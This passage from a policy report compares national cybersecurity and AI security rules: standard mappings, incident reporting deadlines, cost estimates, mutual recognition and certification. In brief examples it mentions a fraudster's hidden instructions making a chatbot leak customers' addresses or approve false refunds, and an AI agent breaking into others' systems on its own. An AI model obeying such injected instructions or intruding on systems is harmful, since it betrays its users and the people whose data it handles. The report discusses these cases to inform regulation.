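EN 304 223 is the obvious standard to map the others to at the moment, because it is free, covers more kinds of AI system than most of them, and already has mappings to the NIST and Singaporean documents. It would still need mappings to ISO/IEC 27090, prEN 18282 and the Chinese standards. The mapping to prEN 18282 is needed even though there is already one to the AI Act, because the Act sets the legal requirement and the draft standard describes a way to meet it.

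Comparing documents through a hub saves work but loses information. Suppose the hub has 100 requirements and two other documents each match 80 of them. The two documents could share all 80 of those requirements, or as few as 60 (80 + 80 − 100). A company that has satisfied one document cannot tell from the totals how close it is to satisfying the other, and has to check line by line.

Mapping through a hub also loses anything the hub does not contain. The definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282 includes retrieved data, as the one in ISO/IEC 27090 apparently does, but the one in ETSI EN 304 223 does not. If the first two documents were mapped only to EN 304 223, the mappings would not show that they agree on this point, and a company might test for the altered file of notes twice without realising that one test could cover both. A direct mapping between the two would show the match.

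Mappings also go out of date. With a hub, a change to one of the outer documents requires revising one table, but a change to the hub requires revising all five. If CEN and CENELEC leave the enquiry comments on prEN 18282 for later, they may be working on a second version soon after the first, and a mapping to the first version could quickly become outdated.

### Why a regulator can ignore a mapping

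If a mapping shows that two requirements match, a test report for one may be relevant to the other. But a regulator judging a product also needs to know whether the laboratory tested the same version of the CV system, with the same connections and permissions, and whether the laboratory's attacks were hard enough. A mapping cannot show this because it compares only the texts of the requirements.

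A mapping between standards can also hide differences in how strict their requirements are. EN 304 223 only recommends independent testers, so a developer can test its own product and still comply. If a law required an outside tester, a mapping that simply linked the two testing requirements would make the developer's report look more useful than it was.

The larger obstacle is that, in the EU, only a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal creates a presumption of compliance. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and cites it only if the assessment is positive.

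ETSI's report mapping EN 304 223 to the AI Act is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity. A provider can still put its ETSI evidence in the technical file and argue that it meets Article 15(5), but it would have to prove compliance itself.

A similar table can have legal weight if the right authority adopts the document that contains it. Annex ZA of prEN 18282 lists the AI Act requirements that the standard is meant to cover. If the Commission cites the finished standard, the annex will help show how far the presumption of conformity extends.

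That presumption can be narrow. CEN and CENELEC describe EN 18286 as also addressing cybersecurity, but the presumption that Arthur Cox reports covers only Article 17, on quality management. Even if the provider of the CV system followed EN 18286 perfectly, it would still have to show separately that the system could resist hidden instructions.

Regulators outside the EU do not have to follow either document. Singapore's agency could read ETSI's mapping to the agency's guidelines and find that a European company had already done most of what they advise. It could then accept the company's records, ask for more, or assess the company from scratch, and nothing in the mapping would require it to explain its choice.

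## What happens where cybersecurity rules were never aligned?

Governments mostly wrote their rules for ordinary cybersecurity without comparing them first, so those rules give some idea of what could happen to AI security if each country set its own rules separately. Incident reporting is the clearest case. A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to tell several authorities, each with its own definition of an incident, reporting form and deadline.

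Evans and Noro illustrate this with a breach at an EU bank and a ransomware attack on an American hospital. Both examples include some reports that the victim probably would not have to send today, but several others are still required.

### A breach at a European bank

Suppose staff at a German bank notice at 9 am on a Monday that an intruder has copied customer records. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on the IT resilience of financial firms, has applied since January 2025. It requires the bank to notify its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the bank classifies the incident at 1 pm, the notice is due by 5 pm. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and requires a separate notice to the data protection authority within 72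 hours of becoming aware, by 9 am on Thursday.

Evans and Noro add a third report, an early warning to the national incident response team within 24 hours. It comes from NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive for important sectors such as energy, transport and health. However, *What Is the Impact of the EU's New Network and Information Systems*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, notes that NIS2 leaves out financial institutions that comply with DORA's rules on IT risk. So the bank would probably send two reports under EU law, although DORA lets a member state ask for a copy of the first one for its response team.

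If the attack also reached the bank's branch in India, its first reporting deadline would be 3 pm, two hours before the German supervisor's, because India's national response team, CERT-In, has required reports within six hours since 2022.

The deadlines also start at different moments. The Indian and GDPR deadlines run from when the bank learns of the breach, but DORA's four hours run from when it classifies the incident. A bank that takes longer to decide how serious the breach is gets more time for its DORA notice, up to the 24-hour limit, but no extra time for the other two.

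### A ransomware attack on an American hospital

A publicly traded hospital company could have to file more reports than the bank if criminals encrypted its patient records and it paid them to restore access.

| Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, on the attack | The hospital reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred | 72 hours | Not in force |
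| CISA, on the ransom | The payment | 24 hours | Not in force |
| Investors, through a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company decides that the incident matters to investors | 4 business days | In force |
| The federal health department | The hospital discovers a breach affecting 500 or more patients | 60 days | In force |
| State attorneys general | Depends on the state | 30 to 90 days in many states | In force |

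The requirement to report to CISA comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent it for White House review on 1 October. The reporting duties begin only after publication. In late November, National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecast publication in early 2027.

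Congress passed CIRCIA partly to reduce duplicate reporting, but the law will at first add another report. A company can avoid this extra report if it already reports to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The benefit to the hospital will therefore depend on which agreements CISA signs. CISA estimated in its proposal that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

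### Which differences have a purpose?

A 2023 review by the US Department of Homeland Security found federal deadlines ranging from one hour to four business days. According to Evans and Noro, electricity grid operators and cloud companies that serve the federal government have one hour, pipeline and rail companies have 24 hours, and defence contractors have 72. The SEC allows four business days. Including privacy laws, such as those the hospital has to follow, would extend the range to 90 days.

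*Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements, though cybersecurity is only a small part of many of them. Of the 117, 48 regulations from 27 agencies require companies to report incidents. Financial firms alone may fall under 15 of them. GAO calls the rules only "potentially duplicative" because it compared their texts and did not check how many reports any one company sends.

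Some of the differences are sensible. A blackout can spread from one grid operator to others in minutes, so a one-hour reporting deadline may help them. The SEC filing is public and meant for investors, so it is a poor place for technical details that could help another attacker. A single deadline for every report would either rush the information given to investors or delay warnings to defenders.

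The purpose of the different definitions and forms is less obvious. Evans and Noro point out that one regulator may define a serious incident by the number of people affected and another by how long a service was down, so a company has to assess the same attack twice. Staff then copy the facts into several forms, which takes time and introduces errors. The paper recommends common thresholds and a machine-readable base form to which each sector or country could add fields.

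It also recommends a common deadline for first notices, modeled on GDPR's 72 hours. This would help companies that need time to find out what happened. But India would receive warnings up to 66 hours later than it does now, and other countries' defenders could lose time too. A shared form would save companies much of the same work without delaying warnings.

### One directive, 27 national laws

The EU has tried to align cybersecurity rules since 2016, and NIS2 is its second attempt. Because NIS2 is a directive, each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law, and the deadline was 17 October 2024. *Navigating NIS 2*, by the law firm Pillsbury, notes that relatively few states met it. By mid-2025, 14 of the 27 had fully transposed the directive, according to a count by the consultancy FTI Consulting that Evans and Noro cite.

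That number has since risen to at least 15, as Germany's law took effect in December 2025. Even with these laws, companies that operate across the EU may still face up to 27 sets of national rules, because NIS2 sets a minimum and governments can add to it. The International Bar Association's *The NIS2 Directive* concludes that legal harmonisation is not yet complete in practice.

The delay affected defenders as well as companies. A hospital in a country without a NIS2 law had no duty under the directive to send an early warning, so an attack there could go unreported, while the same attack in a neighbouring country with such a law had to be reported within 24 hours. The OECD calls such gaps blind spots.

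Still, NIS2 brought countries closer together. The OECD notes that before the first NIS directive, some member states had no comparable cybersecurity rules. Companies now start from a common list of sectors, basic security measures and reporting duties.

DORA and GDPR went further because they are EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state, so the German bank would have the same deadlines in Spain. The bank's case and NIS2's slow start suggest that the legal form of an agreement can matter as much as its wording. Countries outside the EU have no equivalent of an EU regulation, so an international agreement on AI security would depend on national laws, as NIS2 does.

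### What do the differences cost?

Companies often claim that differing rules take money and people away from security. The claim is plausible, but the figures people quote for it mostly measure the cost of having rules at all.

The best-known figure is that chief information security officers spend 30% to 50% of their time on compliance. It came from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, which wrote that many security chiefs in finance reported spending that much time. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director included this response, one of 86, in its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), and stated that the summaries did not represent its own views. The OECD quotes the figure from that document.

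The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents banks, gave the same range in a letter supporting a US bill to align cybersecurity rules. It attributed the range to "several firms" in a survey of financial institutions but did not say how many had answered. The institute and the council may have used the same survey. So the figure describes some American financial firms, which are among the most heavily regulated companies, but the OECD's report gives it without linking it to finance.

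It also does not measure the burden of incident reporting, because ONCD's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* explicitly excluded views on incident-reporting rules. A security chief would spend some time on compliance even if every regulator had the same rules, so the share of that time caused by differences between rules is unknown.

The largest sum the OECD cites is €31.2 billion a year, the estimated cost of NIS2 to EU businesses. It comes from Frontier Economics' *Assessing the Economic Impact of EU Initiatives on Cybersecurity* (2023). Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, commissioned the study and has an interest in the subject because several European countries have restricted its equipment on security grounds. The estimate covers the extra specialists, software and hardware companies would need to follow NIS2. Much of that spending should improve security,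 and companies would need most of it even if all 27 national laws were identical.

The consultancy's summary gives the same figure, €31.2 billion, for the loss to EU GDP from discriminatory trade measures, such as bans on particular suppliers. The match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be careful with both numbers.

Other organisations have reused the estimate. DIGITALEUROPE's *The Download* (2024) puts the combined cost of NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, at €60.2 billion. It argues that companies should spend this money on training and hiring cybersecurity experts instead. But the €31.2 billion already includes the cost of hiring such experts, so DIGITALEUROPE is counting some of the spending it wants as waste.

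The OECD's other figures have similar limits. Its estimate that a medium-sized company pays €200,000 to €500,000 to comply with NIS2 comes from a web page by the company Tisalabs. The forecast that security budgets would rise by 12% to 22% comes from the European Commission's 2020 impact assessment, which predates NIS2. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, which surveyed 1,350 organisations, is a better source. It found that 89% expected to need more security staff to comply, but this figure concerns NIS2 itself, not the differences between national versions.

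| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% of security chiefs' time | An American financial industry council | All compliance work |
| €31.2 billion a year | Frontier Economics, for Huawei | Following NIS2 |
| €200,000 to €500,000 per medium-sized company | A company's web page | Following NIS2 |
| 12% to 22% more security spending | The European Commission's forecast | Following NIS2 |
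| 89% of organisations need more staff | ENISA's survey | Following NIS2 |
| €60.2 billion | DIGITALEUROPE, partly from the Huawei-funded estimate | Following NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act |

If a hypothetical company spends €350,000 to comply with NIS2 in Germany and then €40,000 to adapt its forms and procedures for France, only the €40,000 is the cost of differing rules. The €350,000 is the cost of having rules. The OECD makes this distinction, but the NIS2 figures in its chapter on fragmentation all measure the cost of having rules.

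A few sources come closer to measuring the differences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Focus Regulatory Harmonization Efforts on Coregulatory Models* describes a profile in which the financial industry merged more than 2,400 regulatory expectations into 277 control objectives. That is nearly nine expectations per objective, which suggests a great deal of repetition. But the ratio measures overlap in the text of the rules, and a company may be able to satisfy nine similar expectations with one piece of work.

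Evans and Noro also cite a survey on privacy law. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send personal data to the United States. Of the companies that then reassessed their contracts, 92% reported a moderate or high cost. This survey comes closer to measuring the cost of a legal mismatch, but business associations ran it, and the companies rated their costs rather than giving amounts.

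The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* found "no clear account of the scope of the problem". The OECD likewise knows of no study that directly quantifies the effect of fragmented cybersecurity rules on innovation. The OECD's paper and the one by Evans and Noro both report that companies find differing rules burdensome, but their evidence comes partly from the same discussions. Schmitt, Bernat and Kim, who drafted the OECD paper, acknowledge discussions at a November 2025 roundtable that Evans and Noro also drew on. An industry group helped to organise the roundtable, and Microsoft supported Evans and Noro's work.

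The evidence on security is also mostly testimony. Industry participants told GAO that reporting to several agencies leaves less time for responding to the attack. An American advisory committee on telecoms security, cited by the OECD, warned that companies choose security measures to avoid trouble with regulators rather than to reduce risk. Evans and Noro suggest that complicated forms discourage small firms from reporting, and note that about two-thirds of British businesses that suffered a breach told no outside body. That proportion does not show why they didn't report, because many breaches are minor and need not be reported.

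An experiment could settle much of this. Evans and Noro propose an international "sandbox" in which companies report real or simulated incidents to several national authorities. If the organisers timed staff filling in one common form and then five national ones, the difference would directly measure the extra work that fragmentation creates.

### Cloud certification: a dispute about ownership

Cloud companies sell the same service in many countries, so a single European security certificate would be useful to them and their customers. ENISA has worked on one, the European cloud certification scheme (EUCS), since about 2020. By the start of 2026, the EU had not adopted it.

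The main dispute was over who could get the top certificate. *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, describes a leaked August 2023 draft that would have kept non-European companies out of the highest level of assurance through rules on ownership, headquarters, staff and data location. Supporters of such rules worry that a foreign government could order its own companies to hand over European data. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership rules, and some governments objected to that too.

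ECIPE estimated that the 2023 rules would cost the EU between €29 billion and €610 billion of annual GDP, depending on how many uses of the cloud they covered. The high figure is 21 times the low one, so the estimate is mainly evidence of how much the cost depended on the rules' scope.

While the EU argued, countries kept their own schemes. France's SecNumCloud limits foreign ownership and control, whereas Germany's C5 catalogue does not. An American cloud company could satisfy C5 by improving its security, but that would not bring it within SecNumCloud's limits. A shared technical standard cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about who owns and controls the provider rather than about technology.

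Certification is easier within one government. The OECD cites FedRAMP, the American programme that lets federal agencies share security reviews of cloud services. Those agencies follow the same laws and agree on which suppliers are foreign.

### Post-quantum encryption: the same algorithms, different dates

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so countries are moving to post-quantum encryption designed to resist such machines. In August 2024, NIST published standards for the first three algorithms after a competition open to cryptographers from any country. Britain, Canada, Australia and many EU countries recommend algorithms from that competition.

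Governments set different deadlines for replacing the old public-key algorithms. Australia's cybersecurity agency told organisations to stop using them by the end of 2030. Britain and the EU both published plans in 2025 to complete most of the change by 2035. The EU set an earlier deadline of the end of 2030 for high-risk systems, while Britain set 2031 for its highest priorities. Each government can also bring its dates forward without asking the others.

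Different dates are a much smaller obstacle than different algorithms. A company that prepares its product for Australia in 2030 can sell the same version in Britain. Two computers also need a common algorithm to set up an encrypted connection, and the shared standards provide one. The difficulty arises when organisations in countries with earlier and later dates need to connect. If an Australian bank is ready but a supplier abroad is not, the bank has to cut the connection, pay to help the supplier, or keep the old encryption running for longer than Australia's agency advises.

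The agreement on algorithms is also incomplete. South Korea has chosen its own post-quantum algorithms, and China has begun to develop separate standards. Companies that sell in these countries may need to support several sets of algorithms.

When ENISA surveyed organisations in Europe, only 4% were investing in post-quantum encryption and another 14% planned to. Most had yet to start, so differences between national timetables were a later problem.

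### Reporting rules for AI incidents

As with cybersecurity incident reporting, legislators in California, New York and the EU have each set their own deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
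| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, 10 days after a death, or 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | With the high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |

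A developer that discovered a reportable incident on 1 March 2027 would have until 4 March to report it to New York and until 16 March to report it to California, unless lives were at risk. A company can meet both deadlines and send the same facts to both states, but it would have more difficulty knowing which incidents it must report.

Suppose thieves copy a powerful model's files from its developer's servers, and nobody is hurt. California's definition of a reportable incident covers stolen model files only when the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so the theft alone would probably not require a report there. The EU's voluntary code counts such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. European officials could therefore learn of a theft in California before the Californian authority did.

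AI rules also add to the rules for ordinary incidents. If the thieves took personal data as well, GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline could apply, and a listed American company might have to file a disclosure for investors. If an AI agent breaks into someone else's systems on its own, the incident may count as an attack under one law and a malfunction under another.

The frontier laws don't cover most companies that use AI, such as the shops in Britain, Germany and the United States that bought the customer-service chatbot. If a fraudster's hidden instructions made the chatbot reveal customers' addresses, the shops might have to report a data breach, and British and German law would both give them 72 hours. But if the instructions only made it approve false refunds, without exposing personal data, the shops probably wouldn't have to report it to anyone. Defenders in the other two countries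 would then learn about the attack only if the company chose to share it.

The laws are recent enough that legislators can still align them. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of the state's own reporting duty, but Congress has not passed such a law. SB 53 makes no similar provision for New York's law or the EU's.

### Repairs under way

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would let companies report cybersecurity incidents and data breaches to all the relevant authorities through a single entry point. The Commission also proposed common templates for data breach notices. According to the OECD, legislators were still working on the package in early 2026.

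A single entry point would let the German bank report through one website instead of making two separate submissions. The bank would still have to decide whether the breach is major under DORA or a risk to customers under GDPR, because the laws themselves set those tests. Evans and Noro suggest building on the reporting platform that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. That Act also adds a reporting duty, requiring makers of digital products to give notice within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in those products.

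The EU and the United States have also compared their rules, in a project that the Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security announced in 2024. ENISA and CISA wrote the comparison, which covers definitions and thresholds, deadlines, the contents of reports, how companies submit them, how authorities combine them, and what becomes public. It maps the two sets of rules but changed no deadline on either side. Both sets were also unsettled, because the American one consisted of recommendations and the European one was a directive that most member states had yet to put into law.

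The two sides agreed in August 2025 to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity. Mutual recognition would commit them to more than a comparison does, but so far they have only agreed to negotiate it.

The United States has been slow to align its own cybersecurity rules. ONCD began exploring a pilot in which one regulator would accept another's findings, and in June 2024 it expected to finish in 2025. In July 2026, GAO concluded that federal efforts had made limited progress, and ONCD had not answered the questions GAO first sent it in September 2025. *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom*, by the law firm Wiley, notes delays, pauses and inactivity in several of the federal projects.

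Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements. Whether it fits them will be clear once the rule is published. According to MeriTalk, industry participants also asked GAO for common definitions across American and foreign rules, which CIRCIA cannot provide.

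CISA has meanwhile improved its existing incident reporting form. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the form now has room for details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and the model for ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI. The change helps defenders compare reports, and CISA could make it without waiting for the final rule.

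Financial regulators have gone furthest in aligning cybersecurity rules across borders. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's largest economies, consulted on how to make incident reports more alike. The FSSCC, the source of the claim about security chiefs' time, welcomed the effort and complained of the "growing complexity" of reporting rules worldwide. In April 2025 the board published a common format with standard fields that computers can read. A bank could one day fill in the same fields for its regulators in Frankfurt and Mumbai, though each authority decides how much of the format to use and keeps its own deadlines.

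## When does one country accept another's security checks?

Mutual recognition is a bigger step for a government than adopting a shared incident form, because the government has to rely on foreign inspectors' checks.

Governments already accept each other's checks on medicines. Evans and Noro describe agreements under which regulators in the EU, the United States, Japan and elsewhere rely on each other's factory inspections and do not retest imported batches. The main cybersecurity agreements cover IT products and smart home devices. Governments did not design them for AI, but an agreement on AI would have to settle the same points.

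### The parts of an agreement

Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a smart speaker in Singapore with a security label. The two governments need five things:

1. They need an equivalent requirement. Officials compare the two sets of rules and decide which Korean level protects users about as well as which Singaporean one. A mapping helps, but someone still has to judge whether the protection is equal.
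2. They need approved laboratories. Korean officials check that a laboratory can test speakers properly, and Singapore relies on that decision. Many countries judge laboratories by ISO/IEC 17025, a standard on the competence of testing laboratories.
3. They need a certificate or label. A Korean agency reviews the laboratory's report and issues a label that Singapore's agency can verify.
4. They need an agreed scope, which sets out the types of product and the levels of testing that each side will accept.
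5. They need a way to withdraw trust, such as inspecting each other's work, suspending a laboratory or ending the agreement.

Agreements differ in whose rules the laboratory applies. Under many older agreements, a laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules. The company avoids dealing with a foreign laboratory, but it still needs a separate test for each market. If the importing country also accepts the exporting country's rules as equivalent, one test is enough for both markets.

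Evans and Noro want cybersecurity regulators to copy a mechanism in the GDPR. The European Commission can decide that another country protects personal data as well as the EU does, and companies can then send data there without extra safeguards. Evans and Noro count 16 countries with this status. These "adequacy decisions" are one-sided, however, because the Commission does not need a similar decision in return.

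### The Common Criteria for IT products

The Common Criteria are an international method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The OECD cites the arrangement for recognizing Common Criteria certificates as an effort to make them valid across borders. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States started the arrangement in 1998, and about 30 countries now belong. Some members, such as the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, issue certificates. Others, such as Finland and Israel, only accept them, which spares them the cost of running their own scheme. Britain switched from issuing certificates to only accepting them in 2019. China and Russia are not members.

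The method has seven assurance levels, which measure how closely evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. At level 2, they study a description of the design, test the product and look for fairly simple attacks. At level 4, they also examine some of the source code.

Members originally accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the normal limit to level 2, with a transition period for existing work. They still accept level 4 where experts from several countries have jointly written detailed requirements for that type of product.

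The members lowered the highest level they would accept from one another because they wanted results that were comparable, repeatable and affordable. The manufacturer writes a document that sets out which security functions the evaluators should examine and which threats they should assume, so two firewalls could both reach level 4 after evaluators had examined different things. Higher levels also cost more and took longer, so a manufacturer might have released a newer version by the time the certificate arrived.

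A smaller group of European countries kept a higher limit under a separate agreement. They accepted certificates up to level 4 for products in general and up to level 7 for smart cards and similar devices, which a few specialist laboratories had tested for years. Countries were willing to rely on deeper evaluations when they knew the laboratories well and had agreed how to test that kind of product.

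The arrangement's public list contains more than a thousand certified products, so manufacturers use the scheme. The list does not show how often a foreign government relied on a certificate instead of running its own tests. Members can refuse to recognize a certificate if doing so would conflict with their national laws, and a certificate does not oblige anyone to buy the product.

### Labels for smart home devices

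In 2020 ETSI adopted EN 303 645, its standard for smart devices, which it based on Britain's 2018 code. The standard's requirements include a ban on shared default passwords, a public way to report flaws, and software updates.

The standard was a convenient common base because it is short and free, and a laboratory can check many of its requirements by examining the device. In 2021 ETSI also published a test specification, TS 103 701. Under it, the manufacturer declares which provisions its device meets and supplies supporting information, and the laboratory checks both the documents and the device. Finland, Singapore and Germany all drew on the standard for their labels.

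Singapore's label has four levels. Level 1 covers basic requirements such as unique passwords and updates, and Level 2 adds evidence that the manufacturer considered security from the design stage. At Level 3, an outside laboratory also examines the software, and at Level 4 it tries to break into the device.

| Partner | Signed | Partner's label that counts | Singapore level | Check behind the partner's label |
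|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | October 2021 | Finnish cybersecurity label | 3 | Outside laboratory |
| Germany | October 2022, with a further arrangement in October 2024 | German IT security label | 2 | Mainly the manufacturer's own declaration |
| South Korea | October 2024, in force 1 January 2025 | Basic level of the Korean certification | 3 | Outside laboratory |

Singapore accepts a foreign label at a higher level when the label involves more independent testing. Germany's cybersecurity agency reviews manufacturers' declarations but does not require a laboratory test before it issues its label, so Singapore accepts the German label at a lower level than the Finnish one, even though both draw on the same standard.

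The Korean arrangement covers smart home assistants, gateways that connect devices to the internet, and similar products. According to Evans and Noro, the agencies formalised it on 16 October 2024, and it took effect 77 days later. Those 77 days don't include the time they spent comparing their schemes beforehand, which was probably the harder part.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may reduce the value of the agreements with Finland and Germany, because its security requirements become mandatory in December 2027. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reports that ETSI has begun the approval process for 17 standards to support the Act. A Singaporean label will not show that a speaker complies with the Act unless the EU agrees to accept the label. Finland and Germany cannot make that decision for the EU, although they could still recognise the label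 for voluntary purposes.

### Recognition withdrawn and recognition promised

In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the EU–US Privacy Shield, an agreement on personal data. The European Commission had approved it in 2016, and more than 5,000 companies had joined by promising to follow its privacy rules. The court objected that American surveillance law gave the authorities too much access to the data and gave Europeans no adequate way to challenge it.

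The decision took effect at once, so even companies that had followed every rule lost their legal basis for transfers because of laws they did not control. Many fell back on standard contracts, which they now had to reassess. In the industry survey that Evans and Noro cite, only half of the companies initially did so. The court had struck down an earlier arrangement in 2015, and the Commission approved a third in 2023.

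A certificate for an AI system could fail in the same way. A German authority might trust an American laboratory's tests and still reject its certificate because American law could force the supplier to hand over customers' data. The dispute over European cloud certificates shows that governments care about such laws. An agreement could give companies more warning by setting a notice period and stating what happens to existing certificates, but a court could still overrule it.

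Recognition can also end because of a political decision about something else. When Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, its certification bodies lost the right to approve products under EU law. One of them, BSI, could continue through its Dutch subsidiary, but smaller bodies without an EU office did not have that option.

In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement on testing and inspection for goods such as telecoms equipment, electrical products and medicines. Some parts worked, but the section on electrical safety never did. Regulators began relying on each other's inspections of medicine factories only in 2017, after assessing each other's inspectors.

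In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to negotiate on cybersecurity. Evans and Noro call this a sign that mutual recognition has support "at the highest political level", but they also describe progress since 1998 as slow. More practically, the statement confirms that American assessors can receive EU approval to check radio equipment, including its cybersecurity, against European rules. An American manufacturer could then use a local laboratory for the European test, although it would still need a separate test for any American requirement.

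### How much does recognition save?

Evans and Noro write that the agreement between Singapore and South Korea already lowers costs for businesses, but they give no figures for products recognised, days saved or fees avoided. They note that trade in electrical and electronic goods between the two countries grew by 78%, from $7.31 billion in 2019 to $13.02 billion in 2024. The agreement cannot have caused this growth, because it took effect later. They say it remains to be seen whether the agreement will add to the growth.

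Trade research gives better support for mutual recognition in general. Evans and Noro cite a 2018 OECD study that found recognising other countries' conformity assessments had "significant, positive and rather strong trade effects". The study covers trade agreements as a whole. Its result may not apply to voluntary security labels, because a manufacturer can usually sell a device without one.

The agencies that issue labels could supply the missing evidence by publishing how many products received a label through recognition, and how the fees and waiting times compared with those for an ordinary application. South Korea's internet security agency has offered to share the structure of its agreement with other countries at an OECD forum, and it could share these records there too. Evans and Noro also propose a single database of existing agreements, so that companies can see which ones they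 could use.

### Forty-five agreements or one

If each country signs a separate agreement with every other, *n* countries need *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 agreements. Ten countries need 45, and an eleventh would add ten more. A multilateral agreement replaces these with a single text that new countries can join.

| Route | Agreements for ten countries | When an eleventh joins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
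| Every pair signs its own | 45 | Ten more | Terms vary from pair to pair |
| One country signs with each of the others | 9 | One more | The other nine do not recognise each other |
| All sign one agreement | 1 | One signature | Everyone has to trust every member's checks |

Singapore's agreements on security labels are bilateral. Finland accepts Singapore's label and Singapore accepts South Korea's, but neither agreement obliges Finland to accept the Korean label. A Korean manufacturer that wants recognition in Finland might have to obtain a full Singaporean label first.

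A single agreement among many countries is harder to reach than one between two, and it can limit which security checks members recognise, as the Common Criteria show. Two countries that know each other's laboratories can accept demanding tests, but a group of 30 has to settle on a level of testing that all its members trust.

Countries can also combine the routes. In February 2025 the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, signed a common framework for recognising each other's testing and certification bodies. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC has had a shared arrangement for telecoms equipment since 1998, but it applies only between governments that choose to recognise each other. With a shared text, governments do not have to negotiate each agreement from scratch, and each still decides which others to trust.

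The EU can go further because it can make law for its members. A European cybersecurity certificate is valid in all 27 countries, which would otherwise need 351 two-country agreements. Even so, the OECD reports that the Commission's Digital Omnibus would align certification under several EU laws so that every member accepts a certificate granted in any one of them.

### What a check against EN 304 223 would involve

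An AI security agreement would need a common way to check systems. TS 104 216, ETSI's companion to EN 304 223, is meant to provide guidance on this, but it was still in development in January 2026.

The provisions themselves show what an assessor would have to check at the company that sells its chatbot in three countries:

| Requirement | What the assessor could do | Would two assessors agree? |
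|---|---|---|
| Publish hashes for model files given to others | Calculate the hash of the delivered file and compare it | Almost always |
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Find the policy and send a test report | Almost always |
| Test the plans for incidents and recovery | Read the records of the last exercise | Usually |
| Record where public training data came from | Pick sources at random and look for their records | Usually |
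| Give the AI only the permissions it needs | List what the chatbot can do in the shop's order system and ask why | Not always, because "needed" is a judgement |
| Design the system to withstand attacks | Attack it | Often not, because it depends on the attacks |

The assessor would also need to know who is responsible for each provision. Because the company and the shops have separate duties, the company's certificate could cover only the company's duties. It would remain accurate even if a shop then set the chatbot up unsafely.

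A scheme would also have to decide whether to require the 23 provisions that contain only "should". If Britain certified companies on the "shall" provisions alone and Germany on all 72, the two certificates would not be equivalent, even though both countries used the same text.

### A certificate for a system that changes

Common Criteria certificates apply to a particular version of a product. After a small change, the manufacturer can ask the certification body to confirm that the certificate still holds, but a large change needs a new evaluation. Software companies already find this slow, and an AI system can change more often and in more ways. The chatbot company may retrain its model, edit the instructions that guide it or connect it to a new database. If the company uses another supplier's model, the supplier may also replace that model.

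EN 304 223 only partly addresses updates made after a system has been tested. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but it does not define "major", and a company could skip the new test and still comply. It also recommends that developers let operators preview changes and choose between versions of a model, which would help an operator keep using the version that a laboratory tested.

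The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A provider of a system that keeps learning can describe the expected changes in advance, and those changes do not count as substantial. The exception makes certificates more practical, but a foreign regulator accepting one would have to trust both the original assessment and the provider's description of what might change.

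ETSI (2026) argues that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI. Its specification TS 104 008 instead describes continuous assessment, in which a provider turns legal requirements into measurements, collects evidence automatically and detects failures as they occur. The specification covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security.

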